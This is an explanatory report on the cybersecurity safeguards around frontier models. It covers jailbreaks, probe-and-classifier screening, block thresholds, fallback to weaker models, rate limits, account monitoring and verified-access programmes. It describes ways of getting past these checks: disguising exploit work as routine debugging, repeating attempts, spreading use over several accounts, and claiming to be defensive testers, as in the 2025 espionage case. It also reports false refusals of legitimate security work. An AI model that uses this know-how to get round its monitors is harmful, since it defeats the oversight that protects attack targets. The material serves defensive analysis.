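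Jailbreaks are prompts that get a model to give help it was trained to withhold. Refusal training changes when a model uses its ability to write exploits but doesn't remove that ability. The training also covers only a tiny fraction of the prompts people could write, so some of the others will probably work as jailbreaks. OpenAI expects any model of this kind to have some jailbreaks that work across many different requests, and it tries to make them slow and expensive to find. Before Astra's release, its own searches found new ones that produced help with exploit development even with the other safeguards running, and OpenAI added further protections against them.

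## Classifiers that screen requests and answers

Trained refusals depend on the same model that a jailbreak is meant to manipulate. A classifier adds a second check, which can stop an exchange even after the main model has started to help. The two checks protect best when they make different mistakes. For this reason, OpenAI trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its biology classifiers.

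Judging a difficult exchange takes a fairly capable language model, and running one on all traffic is expensive. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company's first system of this kind, which screened for help with weapons, raised computing costs by 23.7%. Anthropic therefore screens all Fable 5 traffic with a cheap probe, and a separate classifier examines only the exchanges that the probe flags.

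*Constitutional Classifiers++*, by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), gives the fullest account of this design. They built their version to stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Fable 5's cybersecurity version uses the same design, but its error rates and costs could be quite different.

### The probe

Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token it processes. Activations help determine the next token, and the system normally discards them afterwards. They also contain information about the text's purpose, so a simple formula can often use them to separate harmful exchanges from harmless ones.

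The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

z = w · a + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here a is the list of activations, w and b are values learned in training, z is the score, and p is the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful. A score of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a score of 2 gives about 88%.

The main model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. For an open 27-billion-parameter model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate 4-billion-parameter model would need about 8 billion, more than 20,000 times as many. But activations differ between models, so Anthropic has to train a new probe for each one.

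Training a probe to interrupt an answer partway is harder than training it to judge a finished one, because the training labels apply to whole exchanges but the probe has to give a score after every token. Suppose two answers begin with the same explanation of the ticketing bug, then one continues with a patch and the other with a script that collects credits from every theatre. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% on the shared explanation, even though nothing harmful has appeared yet.

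Cunningham and colleagues solved this by giving more weight in training to the points where the probe's harm scores are highest. The probe can then score the explanation as harmless and flag the script when it begins. The weighting also heavily penalises high scores in harmless exchanges, where one false alarm can cut off the rest of an answer. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd word wouldn't trigger the probe.

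The best probe let through about 1.4% of the attacks in about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to break the safeguards. That nearly matched a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifier, so it works better as a first screen than for making the final decision.

### The second classifier

When the probe's score passes a set level, the system sends the exchange to the classifier, which for Sonnet 4.5 was a specially trained Haiku 4.5. The classifier reads the user's request and what the main model has written of its answer so far.

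Anthropic's earlier system had one classifier for requests and another for answers. They missed some attacks in which the answer looked harmless without the request. A single classifier that read the request and answer together more than halved the rate at which testers found serious breaches, but cost 50% more to run. The two-stage design was a way to lower that cost.

The classifier produces its own score, and the system combines it with the probe's:

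z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

Suppose a programmer asks for a test that orders minus two tickets. The probe gives a score of 2, or an 88% chance of harm, because the request resembles an attack. The classifier reads the whole exchange and gives −3, or about 5%. The combined score is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25, or a 44% chance of harm, down from 88% with the probe alone.

The probe's score is worth keeping because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. In the tests, pairing them stopped more attacks than pairing two text classifiers of different sizes. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 confirms that Fable 5 also combines the two outputs, but doesn't give the weights.

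The probe can flag many harmless exchanges because a flag only triggers a second check, which the user doesn't notice. Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on a month of Sonnet 4.5 traffic without letting it block anything. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the combined score would have blocked 0.05%. So the second stage cleared about 109 of every 110 exchanges the probe flagged.

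Suppose that running the larger classifier on all traffic costs 100 units. An earlier two-stage version first screened everything with a smaller language model, at a third of the cost, and passed on about 10% of traffic, for a total of about 33 + 10 = 43 units. Replacing the small model with a probe makes the first stage almost free, and passing on 5.5% of traffic costs 5.5 units, about an eighth of the earlier total. Anthropic estimates that the final system would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

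The evidence that the final system is also harder to break is weaker. Testers found one serious breach in about 198,000 attempts, compared with five in 569,000 for the earlier two-stage version. At the earlier version's rate, they would have found one or two in 198,000 attempts. The probe clearly saved a lot of money without an obvious loss of protection, but it may not have made the system safer.

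To build the classifiers for Fable 5, Anthropic started with examples of prohibited cybersecurity exchanges and added variations that imitate the jailbreaks it worries about most. Automated attackers then searched for weaknesses, and the company trained the classifiers on what they found. It gave extra weight to long agent tasks because these make large-scale abuse possible.

### The threshold and the safety margin

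The system blocks any exchange that scores above a set threshold. The programmer's request scored 44%, so she gets her test if the threshold is 50% but not if it is 30%.

In principle, a developer could set the threshold by comparing how much damage the two possible mistakes do. If missing a harmful request does H units of damage and blocking a legitimate one does C, then blocking a request that has probability p of being harmful makes sense when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × C. The threshold is therefore C / (C + H). If a miss is 99 times as damaging as a false block, the system should block anything with more than a 1% chance of being harmful.

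Nobody knows precisely how much harm results from missing a dangerous request or blocking a legitimate one, and a classifier's scores are not exact probabilities. Developers therefore often set the threshold by deciding what share of ordinary traffic they are willing to block. In most of their comparisons, Cunningham and colleagues set it so that each system blocked 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

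A low threshold creates the safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests that the classifier is set to block. Anthropic made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. Anthropic accepted the extra false refusals so that it could release the model's other abilities sooner.

The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. A jailbreak that makes requests look only slightly safer than they are mostly lets through requests from the margin, which were probably harmless anyway. Anthropic classes the technique that Amazon's researchers found in June 2026 as this kind of jailbreak. But a jailbreak that made exploit development look like routine debugging could get past the whole margin. Widening the margin would also block more defensive work. OpenAI likewise acknowledges that no system can guarantee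 complete prevention "without severely impacting defensive uses".

### Why most blocks can be mistakes

Even a very accurate classifier can block more harmless requests than harmful ones, because attacks are rare. If 100 of a service's 1,000,000 requests are harmful, a classifier that catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest will block 99 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones.

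| | Harmful requests | Legitimate requests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 99 | 9,999 | 10,098 |
| Allowed | 1 | 989,901 | 989,902 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 blocks are correct, or about 1%. The classifier is still effective, since it stops all but one of the harmful requests. But a blocked user is almost certainly innocent, so suspending accounts because of a single block would be a serious mistake.

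Catching the last harmful request would barely change this share, because the false blocks come from the huge number of legitimate requests. To make half of the blocks correct, the developer would have to cut false blocks from 9,999 to 99 by wrongly flagging about 0.01% of legitimate requests instead of 1%. This is another reason to have a second stage, which can clear most of the probe's false alarms before they affect anyone.

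The share of blocks that are correct also depends on who is using the service. If 1% of requests were harmful, the same classifier would make 9,900 correct blocks and 9,900 false ones. A developer that can identify riskier accounts can therefore screen them more strictly, with fewer false blocks for each correct one.

### Fallback instead of a block

Anthropic reduces the cost of false alarms by sending many flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, instead of leaving them unanswered. What happens depends on the product, as Anthropic (2026) explains in the system card:

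- In the web, desktop and mobile apps, Opus 4.8 answers automatically, and the app tells the user which model responded.
- In the standard programming interface, which developers use to build Fable 5 into their own software, the default is a plain block with a stated reason. Developers can turn on automatic fallback or write their own.
- Some other Claude products always use fallback, and developers can't change this.

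An honest programmer might trigger the classifier by mistake when she asks Fable 5 why the ticketing program gives out credits. Opus 4.8 can still explain the missing check, so the false alarm barely disrupts her work. A plain block, by contrast, could stop an automated job halfway through unless the developer had written code to handle it.

Fallback also changes the sensible threshold. A false alarm does less harm, because the user gets the weaker model's answer instead of none. But a correct alarm also prevents less harm, because an attacker still gets whatever help the weaker model will give. Fallback therefore works best for tasks where the weaker model is adequate for ordinary users but much less useful to attackers.

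It can also confuse people evaluating the model. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that independent testers couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 and couldn't easily tell which model had produced an answer. A score listed for Fable 5 could be partly or entirely a score for Opus 4.8.

### Exploit tests with and without safeguards

Anthropic's tests show how much an attacker would lose if a request fell back to Opus 4.8. In the Firefox test, the model being tested receives crashes that an earlier Claude model found in Firefox 147 and must turn one into an exploit that reads a secret and copies it elsewhere. It attacks only the browser's JavaScript engine, without the protective sandbox, so success is easier than in a full attack on the browser. In CyberGym, the model receives a description of a known flaw in an open-source program and must produce an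 input that triggers it.

| Model | Working exploit in Firefox test | Flaw reproduced in CyberGym |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, safeguards off | 88.4% of 250 attempts | 83.8% of 1,507 tasks |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.8% | 78.1% |
| Fable 5 with fallback | Not reported; Anthropic expects about the same as Opus 4.8 | Not reported; Anthropic expects about the same as Opus 4.8 |

Falling back to Opus 4.8 would remove about nine-tenths of the successes on the Firefox test, because Opus 4.8 often gained partial control of the engine but rarely turned this into a working exploit. Fallback would make little difference on CyberGym, because Opus 4.8 is nearly as good at reproducing known flaws. This is reasonable if the aim is to withhold exploit development while still letting defenders confirm bugs. Opus 4.8 also has its own cybersecurity safeguards, so an ordinary customer might get less help than its scores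 suggest.

Anthropic didn't publish separate Fable 5 scores in the system card. It reasons that the classifiers trigger consistently across its cybersecurity tests, so Fable 5 with fallback should perform almost exactly like Opus 4.8. The best evidence for this is from ExploitBench, the set of 41 flaws in the V8 engine, where the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after an average of 27 turns. If Opus 4.8 takes over at that point, it can continue from Fable 5's work, so the combination could do somewhat better than Opus 4.8 alone.

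Anthropic also reports in its launch post that the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of cybersecurity evaluations. The version tested was set to block flagged responses instead of falling back to Opus 4.8, and the tests included no attempts to evade the safeguards. The zero scores therefore show that the classifiers recognise openly offensive work, but adversarial testing is needed to show how they would perform against someone trying to get around them.

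The gap between the safeguarded and unsafeguarded models has probably not narrowed since June. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 matches or exceeds Mythos 5 across its cybersecurity tests, so a request that the classifiers miss could give an attacker at least as much help from the newer model as from Mythos 5.

### Fallback in under 5% of sessions

Anthropic's launch post states that the safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. In the company's early data, more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions had no fallback, meaning the classifiers never replaced the model the customer had chosen. Mistaken fallbacks must therefore have occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions.

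The 5% figure doesn't measure how often security professionals were interrupted. If 200 of 10,000 sessions involve security work, and the classifiers interrupt all 200 plus 1% of the others, they interrupt 298 sessions, or about 3%. The service would stay well under 5% while interrupting every security professional who used it. Similarly, in independent tests, fallback rates varied widely between benchmarks and reached 100% on ProgramBench.

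The 5% figure also combines several kinds of safeguard. Fable 5's classifiers screen for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry requests, and for distillation, the use of a model's answers to train a competitor. At launch, Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. The figure doesn't separate these from cybersecurity requests, or correct alarms from false ones, and it doesn't show how many harmful requests the classifiers missed.

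A session can contain one request or hundreds, and it counts once whether it has one fallback or fifty. If each request had an independent 0.1% chance of being flagged, a 50-request session would have about a 4.9% chance of at least one fallback. The 5% figure is therefore not comparable with the 0.05% block rate for Sonnet 4.5, which counts individual queries and concerns a different subject.

The figure also predates the stricter classifier of late June and the looser rules that followed. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5, which uses the same two-stage design, sends cybersecurity exchanges to Opus 4.8 less often than Fable 5 did.

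### OpenAI's monitors and rerouting

OpenAI used fallback for cybersecurity before Fable 5 existed, and began rerouting suspicious GPT-5.3-Codex traffic to GPT-5.2 in February 2026. It expected this to affect "a very small portion of traffic" but gave no percentage. OpenAI recorded in the request logs which model had responded, began adding notices to its products and asked users to report mistakes.

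Unlike with Fable 5, OpenAI often applied these checks to whole accounts. A programmer flagged for testing the ticketing bug might also get the weaker model for unrelated work. Affected users could regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex by joining the company's verification programme, Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI recognised that verification wouldn't suit everyone and planned to judge individual requests in most cases. A pattern of requests from one account can provide better evidence than any single request. But single alarms are rarely correct, and a mistake that affects an entire account does much more harm than one that affects a single answer.

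The two companies have also used different first stages. Cunningham and colleagues contrast their probe, which checks for signs of an attempted jailbreak, with the topic filter in OpenAI's biology safeguards. That filter only identifies exchanges about biology, and a second classifier that uses more compute then judges whether they are dangerous. A topic filter is harder to evade when a request's subject is obvious, but it also passes on all the harmless exchanges about that subject. A topic filter would probably be less efficient for a coding assistant, since passwords, permissions and bug fixes come up constantly in ordinary programming.

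OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards have since become more like Anthropic's. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 added activation classifiers, which work much like Anthropic's probe. For Astra, the company improved how its safeguards handle context across conversations and gave the monitors more context for accounts it considers high-risk. This should help with attacks spread over several conversations.

Astra also has a monitor for agents that take harmful actions nobody asked for. Its classifiers read the model's written reasoning and actions, and can stop the agent while it is working. For example, the monitor is meant to catch a testing agent that starts using a password for the live ticketing system. In ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may be able to review the action and let the task continue, but in the API the task stops.

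OpenAI warns that these checks will sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long agent tasks and work with no obvious connection to security. Long tasks are especially likely to be interrupted because each action can trigger a false alarm, and a stop near the end can waste hours of work.

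## Rate limits and usage budgets

A rate limit caps how much an account can use in a given time. Unlike a classifier, it doesn't have to identify what a request is for, so an attacker can't get past it with clever wording. However, it also slows down honest users.

Developers usually cap how many requests an account can make and how many text tokens it can send and receive each minute. A usage budget caps the account's total spending, usually per month. According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, customers of its hosted agent service can also make only 300 requests a minute to create agents, work sessions and similar resources. Agents running at the same time share their account's limits. If 64 agents shared a limit of one million text tokens a minute, each could use about 15,600 on average.

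### The token bucket method

Services often enforce these caps with a token bucket, as Anthropic does. "Token" here means a permit to make a request, not a piece of text. The bucket holds up to b permits, and each request uses one. The service adds r permits every second until the bucket is full. If a request arrives when the bucket is empty, the service rejects it and the customer has to wait.

A customer who starts with a full bucket and uses every new permit as it arrives can make at most this many requests in t seconds:

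b + rt

If each request uses one permit, a rate limiter that starts with a full capacity of 100 permits and adds one per second allows 160 requests in the first minute and 3,700 in the first hour. The capacity limits the size of a sudden burst, while the refill rate determines nearly all of the total over longer periods. Anthropic may enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one request per second, which leaves little room for bursts. The same method can count text tokens if long requests use more permits than short ones.

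An attacker who hits a rate limit can wait a few seconds and carry on, so the limit only slows the work. A monthly budget can stop the work before it is finished, because it doesn't refill until the next month.

### Repeated attempts

Volume matters because a model that usually fails may succeed if someone runs it often enough. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

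1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model has a 0.1% chance of writing a working exploit for a particular flaw on each attempt, 100 attempts would give a 9.5% chance of at least one success, and 1,000 attempts would give a 63% chance. A budget of 100 attempts would therefore prevent most of the successes that 1,000 attempts would bring.

Real attempts are rarely independent. The same model tends to get stuck in the same place, and it may be unable to exploit some flaws however often it tries. Suppose it has a 10% chance per attempt of exploiting one flaw in every hundred and no chance with the others. Its average success rate is 0.1%, but after 1,000 attempts on each flaw it will have exploited about 1% of them, rather than the 63% the formula gives. Putting an average success rate into the formula overstates how much repetition helps whenever some tasks are harder than others.

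The formula's result can also be too low. An attacker who reads the error messages from one failed attempt can start the next from a better position, so p rises over time.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives some idea of how much repeated attempts help. Astra succeeded in 59% of runs on average across ten long attack scenarios, so one attempt at each would yield about six successes. Over repeated runs, it solved nine of the ten at least once. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 27%, and OpenAI reports that it solved six. Repetition helped both models, but Sol never solved the other four scenarios.

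Attackers can also try repeatedly to get past a model's refusals. OpenAI tested this with automated attackers that converse with the model and adapt their approach to its answers. For a budget of n attempts, the model passes only if it gives no harmful help in any of them, so the test gets harder as n grows. Astra did better than earlier models, even though OpenAI had kept these attackers out of training and they were quite different from the ones used in training. The test covers only the model, without the classifiers that protect it in normal use.

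Small failure rates could add up quickly over repeated attempts. On OpenAI's fixed set of cybersecurity prompts, Astra failed on 8.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol on 41%. If every new prompt had the same independent chance of working, at least one of ten tries would succeed 59% of the time against Astra and 99.5% of the time against Sol. This is only a rough guide, because a model that resists one prompt will often resist similar ones.

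### Success and token budgets

The best evidence on usage volume comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Its *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, describes tests that AISI and Irregular ran on models released up to November 2025. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

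Success grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, so halving the 50 million budget would lower the model's success rate by only about five points. To remove most of the benefit, a developer would have to cut the budget to a small fraction of its size.

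Usage caps hinder long tasks more than short ones. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates how long a security task can be, in hours of skilled human work, before a model's success rate drops below 80%. For the strongest models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this length from about two hours to 14. In one AISI exercise, an attack on a simulated network that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with a budget below 30 million tokens. In another account of its network exercises, AISI expects performance to keep improving beyond 100 million tokens.

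Agents need more tokens for tasks that take people longer. AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. A token cap could therefore hinder someone attacking a modern browser without affecting someone who wants to know why a ticketing program gives out credits.

AISI thinks extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running an exploit to see whether it succeeds. On a health benchmark, where this kind of feedback is weak, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance from the US standards agency, notes that an attacker can debug an exploit against a local copy of the target as often as they like, but may need it to work the first time against a closely watched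 system. Limits on volume are therefore more relevant to developing an exploit than to using it.

A fixed cap also becomes less effective as models improve. OpenAI gave Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol four tries at each of 262 tasks that involved analysing compiled programs without their source code. Astra solved 99.2% and Sol 68.7%, and Astra used about a quarter as many output tokens as Sol. A token limit low enough to constrain Sol could therefore leave Astra with far more tokens than it needs.

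None of these tests measured a rate limit on a commercial service. AISI's caps ended an attempt permanently, which resembles a monthly budget, while a customer who reaches a per-minute limit can continue after a short wait. Real attackers could also open another account or switch to a model running on their own computer. No public study isolates the effect of rate limits on exploitation, so their benefit can only be inferred from tests like these.

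### The cost of a successful attempt

Attempts cost little compared with a security specialist's pay. With the 50-million-token limit, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular's longest runs cost under $1 on average for easier challenges and up to $20 for most hard ones, with a few approaching $100.

These prices are per attempt, and most attempts may fail. Irregular therefore proposes measuring the cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If each run costs $10 and one in 20 produces a working exploit, each exploit costs $200. Across Irregular's tests, Astra's cost per success was about a third of GPT-5.6 Sol's, assuming the same price per token.

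The cost per success is high when runs are very short, because almost none of them succeed. It falls as the token budget per run grows, then rises again when the extra tokens mostly go to runs that have already gone wrong. A token cap on each task could limit attackers to short runs, where each success costs more. A monthly spending cap doesn't change the cost per success, but it limits how many successes someone can buy.

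### What the published limits allow

The table shows standard limits for the general-access models of Anthropic and OpenAI. The OpenAI figures come from OpenAI's *Rate limits*.

| Model and tier | Requests per minute | Text tokens per minute | Monthly spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.x, Start | 4,000 | 500,000 in, 100,000 out | $500 |
| Fable 5.x, Scale | 13,000 | 4,000,000 in, 800,000 out | $200,000 |
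| Astra, Build | 5,000 | 1,000,000 | $500 |
| Astra, Grow | 15,000 | 40,000,000 | $200,000 |

The per-minute limits would barely slow a single attacker. Even on Astra's lowest paid tier, an attacker could in half an hour use the 30 million tokens that AISI's network exercise required. Searching for a jailbreak takes far fewer tokens. If each attempt used 10,000, the same tier would allow 100 attempts a minute.

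Anthropic's rate limits allow more input than their stated figures, because they don't count input that the service has stored from an earlier request. This can make a big difference for agents, which may resend much of their history at every step. If 80% of the input were stored text, the limit of 500,000 tokens a minute would allow 2.5 million.

The monthly budgets are more of an obstacle, at least on the lower tiers. At AISI's average price, $500 pays for about 50 long runs. If one in 20 succeeded, that would mean two or three exploits a month. The top tiers' budgets would cover 20,000 such runs. These figures are approximate because current models may cost more or less than the ones AISI tested.

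The top tier isn't hard to reach either. OpenAI automatically raises a customer's limit to $200,000 once they have bought $500 of credit in total. Those purchases may show that the customer pays their bills, but they are weak evidence that the customer won't attack anyone.

### Security and shared capacity

Anthropic says it uses limits to "mitigate misuse and manage capacity". New organisations may start on an evaluation tier with lower limits, which rise as they build a history. Anthropic describes this as part of how it prevents fraud and abuse. The lower limits make a new account less useful to an attacker, though Anthropic gives no figures for how much misuse they prevent.

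OpenAI also lists protection against "abuse or misuse" among its reasons for rate limits, but its example is someone flooding the service with requests to disrupt it. Its other reasons are fair access for all customers and a manageable load on its computers. Its advice to companies that build apps on its models is more relevant to exploitation. It recommends that they limit each user's daily, weekly or monthly volume to guard against automated misuse, and consider a manual review for anyone who exceeds the limit.

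OpenAI also appears not to set its general limits according to hacking ability, since Astra has the same limits as Sol, a less capable model. On its lowest standard tier, Anthropic gives Fable a quarter of the tokens per minute that Opus 5 gets, but it doesn't attribute the difference to security, and a shortage of computing capacity could explain it equally well.

In its general table of safeguards, NIST recommends restricting access to dangerous capabilities and limiting users who misuse a model or try to get around its safeguards. The table doesn't list rate limits, but a lower rate limit could be one such restriction. NIST treats scale as a particular danger in cybersecurity because automated attacks can multiply without more people to carry them out. In its example, automating a task that takes 20% of an attacker's time would let them make 25% more attacks, because each attack would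 take 80% as long. NIST warns that the real effect could be smaller or larger.

OpenAI restricts volume in a more targeted way. Astra's misuse monitors look for large-scale vulnerability research by agents and block higher-risk work of this kind for users outside OpenAI's trusted access programme. They might block a user who searches hundreds of programs for flaws, but they wouldn't affect a company that uses millions of tokens to translate documents. However, the monitors have to classify the work, so they can make the same mistakes as any other classifier.

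### Heavy honest use and multiple accounts

Defenders often need to send as many requests as attackers do. A team that checks all its software before every release sends a steady stream of requests about vulnerabilities, and a security company may do this for hundreds of customers. OpenAI lists high-scale scanning among the techniques that serve both defence and attack. A low cap on requests would leave some of this code unchecked, and an attacker needs only one missed flaw.

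Rate limits are especially awkward in emergencies. OpenAI may reject requests when traffic rises too quickly, even if the customer is within the normal limits. As a rule of thumb, it says traffic above one million input tokens a minute should grow by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. At that rate, a security company responding to the disclosure of a serious flaw would need about an hour and a half to go from one million to ten million tokens a minute. Anthropic's monthly caps can also interrupt an audit, because a customer who reaches one has to wait for the next month or get a higher limit.

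A cap may not affect attackers who need only a little help. One answer is enough to explain the ticketing bug, and an attacker doesn't need repeated attempts if the model can write a difficult exploit on its first try. A rate limit still slows longer work, and in that time the software's maker may publish a patch or the model's developer may notice the account.

Both companies set their limits per organisation, so someone with several accounts gets several allowances. With k accounts, a person can send at most k(b + rt) requests in t seconds. Ten accounts with $500 budgets can together spend $5,000 a month, and a stolen account may have a much larger allowance. OpenAI counts stolen accounts among the threats it plans for with Astra. A cap therefore restricts a person only if the developer can tell which accounts they control, which requires identity checks and monitoring across accounts.

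## Account monitoring, suspension and verified access

Most flags on ordinary traffic are mistakes, but several flags on one account can be much stronger evidence than a single one. Suppose again that a classifier catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. An honest customer who sends 100 requests a month will get about one false flag on average, while someone who sends 100 harmful requests will get about 99 flags. If the mistakes are independent, the honest customer has about a 0.3% chance of getting five or more flags in a month.

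A classifier's mistakes are correlated for people who work in security. If it wrongly flags half of the 100 requests a penetration tester makes in a month, the tester will have 50 flags, and the account will look a lot like an attacker's. So developers who monitor accounts for patterns of misuse also verify some customers in advance and let them do security work that the safeguards would otherwise block.

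### What the companies store

A developer has to keep earlier requests to find a pattern in them. The logs that OpenAI uses to detect abuse can contain prompts, answers and the classifiers' verdicts on them. OpenAI keeps these logs for up to 30 days by default for customers who build software on its models. Some businesses have zero data retention, which means OpenAI doesn't keep their prompts or the model's answers after processing a request.

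Anthropic also offered zero retention, but withdrew it for its strongest models when it released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. According to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company now keeps prompts and answers for 30 days on every platform that offers these models. It already stored consumers' conversations, so the change affected only businesses. Anthropic says it made the change because some misuse becomes visible only across many requests.

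By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. If an automated system flags one, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

This deletion limits what an investigation can recover. If Anthropic first notices an account 45 days into a campaign, any unflagged requests from the first 15 days will be gone. An attacker could also spread the work over several months.

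### From a flag to a ban

When an account's activity reaches a set level of risk, OpenAI runs a deeper automated review, and in some cases a person also reviews the account. Repeated attempts to chain exploits or search for vulnerabilities at scale can count against the account, even if each request is dual use. OpenAI may then monitor the account more closely, block more of its requests, ask the user to apply for verified access or remove access to the strongest security capabilities. In the most worrying cases, it suspends or bans the account.

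Astra applies a stricter refusal boundary to higher-risk accounts, which rules out most of the dual-use help it normally gives. If the programmer at the ticketing company had such an account, Astra might refuse to check her code for flaws, even if it would check the same code for another customer, but it could still help her with unrelated work.

That is milder than what OpenAI did in February 2026, when it rerouted whole accounts to a weaker model. OpenAI was already planning to move mostly to request-level checks, but by the time it released Astra, it was using both. Its monitors check individual answers, and the account's record affects how strict the safeguards are.

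One account can also serve thousands of people, for example when a company builds a popular app on OpenAI's models. Banning the account would cut all of them off. The company can attach an identifier to each person's requests so that OpenAI can act against a single user. OpenAI still calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" and accepts that its systems may flag valuable defensive work.

There is little public data on how well enforcement works. Anthropic has analysed 832 of the accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, choosing the cases with enough detail to study. The number doesn't show how many attackers the company missed or how many innocent users it banned.

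Anthropic's September 2026 threat report covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026), only one case involved a Fable or Mythos-class model, and that was a distillation case. This is only mildly encouraging, because Fable 5 was available for just about two months of the period and the report can include only misuse that Anthropic noticed.

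### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gives the fullest account of what monitoring can and can't do. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity that turned out to be the Chinese state-sponsored campaign against about thirty organisations. The attack had run long and steadily enough to trigger detection.

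By the time Anthropic detected the campaign, the attackers had broken into a handful of their targets. Anthropic doesn't give the date of the first intrusion, so outsiders can't tell how long detection took. Its investigators spent the next ten days working out the extent of the campaign. They banned accounts as they found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Anthropic then improved its cybersecurity classifiers and began prototyping systems to detect such attacks earlier.

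Monitoring ended the attackers' use of these accounts, but too late to protect the first victims. Anthropic also found signs that the attackers had given other teams their access to some networks, and banning a Claude account couldn't undo that.

The attackers had told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were doing defensive testing. Verified access is meant to check such claims before the work begins.

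### From Trusted Access for Cyber to Daybreak

OpenAI launched its programme on February 5, 2026. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) says the programme aims to reduce friction for defenders whose dual-use requests the safeguards might otherwise block. Individuals could verify their identity, and companies could request access for a whole team. Willison (2026) reports that individuals had to supply a photo of a government ID, which a firm called Persona processed. Approved users faced fewer interruptions, but OpenAI still prohibited stealing data, creating malware and testing systems without permission.

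In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced plans to expand the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and introduced higher tiers for people willing to undergo more checks. People in the highest tiers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less security work. GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in May. According to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), the first version of GPT-5.5-Cyber was mainly more permissive than ordinary GPT-5.5, and OpenAI didn't expect it to be much more capable.

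The programme is now called Daybreak and has two tiers. Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malware and checking patches. Red is for authorised attacks on systems and controlled vulnerability research. OpenAI's tests for Astra's release show how much a change of access can alter what one model will do:

| Task | Astra, standard access | Astra, Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Write a proof-of-concept exploit | 2.4% completed | 92% completed |
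| Simulate an attack for an authorised test | 7.4% | 76.9% |

Even with Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of requests that OpenAI uses to check that the remaining safeguards work.

However, most Blue members can't currently get these results from Astra, because OpenAI applies the model's standard safeguards unless their organisation also has approval for Red. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra requires Red itself. Blue still reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some older models.

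Approval doesn't automatically turn on the looser safeguards. An administrator chooses which users or projects may have them. In OpenAI's Codex app, the user also has to switch Daybreak on, or the request gets the standard safeguards. A company can therefore keep the standard safeguards for ordinary programming.

### From Project Glasswing to the Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic started with a much smaller group. Project Glasswing, its early-access programme for Claude Mythos Preview, began with roughly 50 partners in April 2026 and grew to 150 in June, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026). Anthropic ran a separate programme, the Cyber Verification Program, for security professionals using its less capable Opus and Sonnet models. In July, it still had only one level of access.

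Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (August 21, 2026) describes Claude Security, a tool that lets more people benefit from Mythos 5 without being able to prompt it. The tool uses the model to scan a business customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes. The ticketing company could get a patch this way, but nobody could use the tool to ask Mythos for a script that drains theatres' accounts. Anthropic is also helping security companies build Mythos into their own products.

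These tools depend less on the customer's honesty, because even a dishonest customer gets only findings and fixes. But a thief with a copy of the code could still use a list of its unpatched flaws, and a penetration tester who needs an exploit won't get one.

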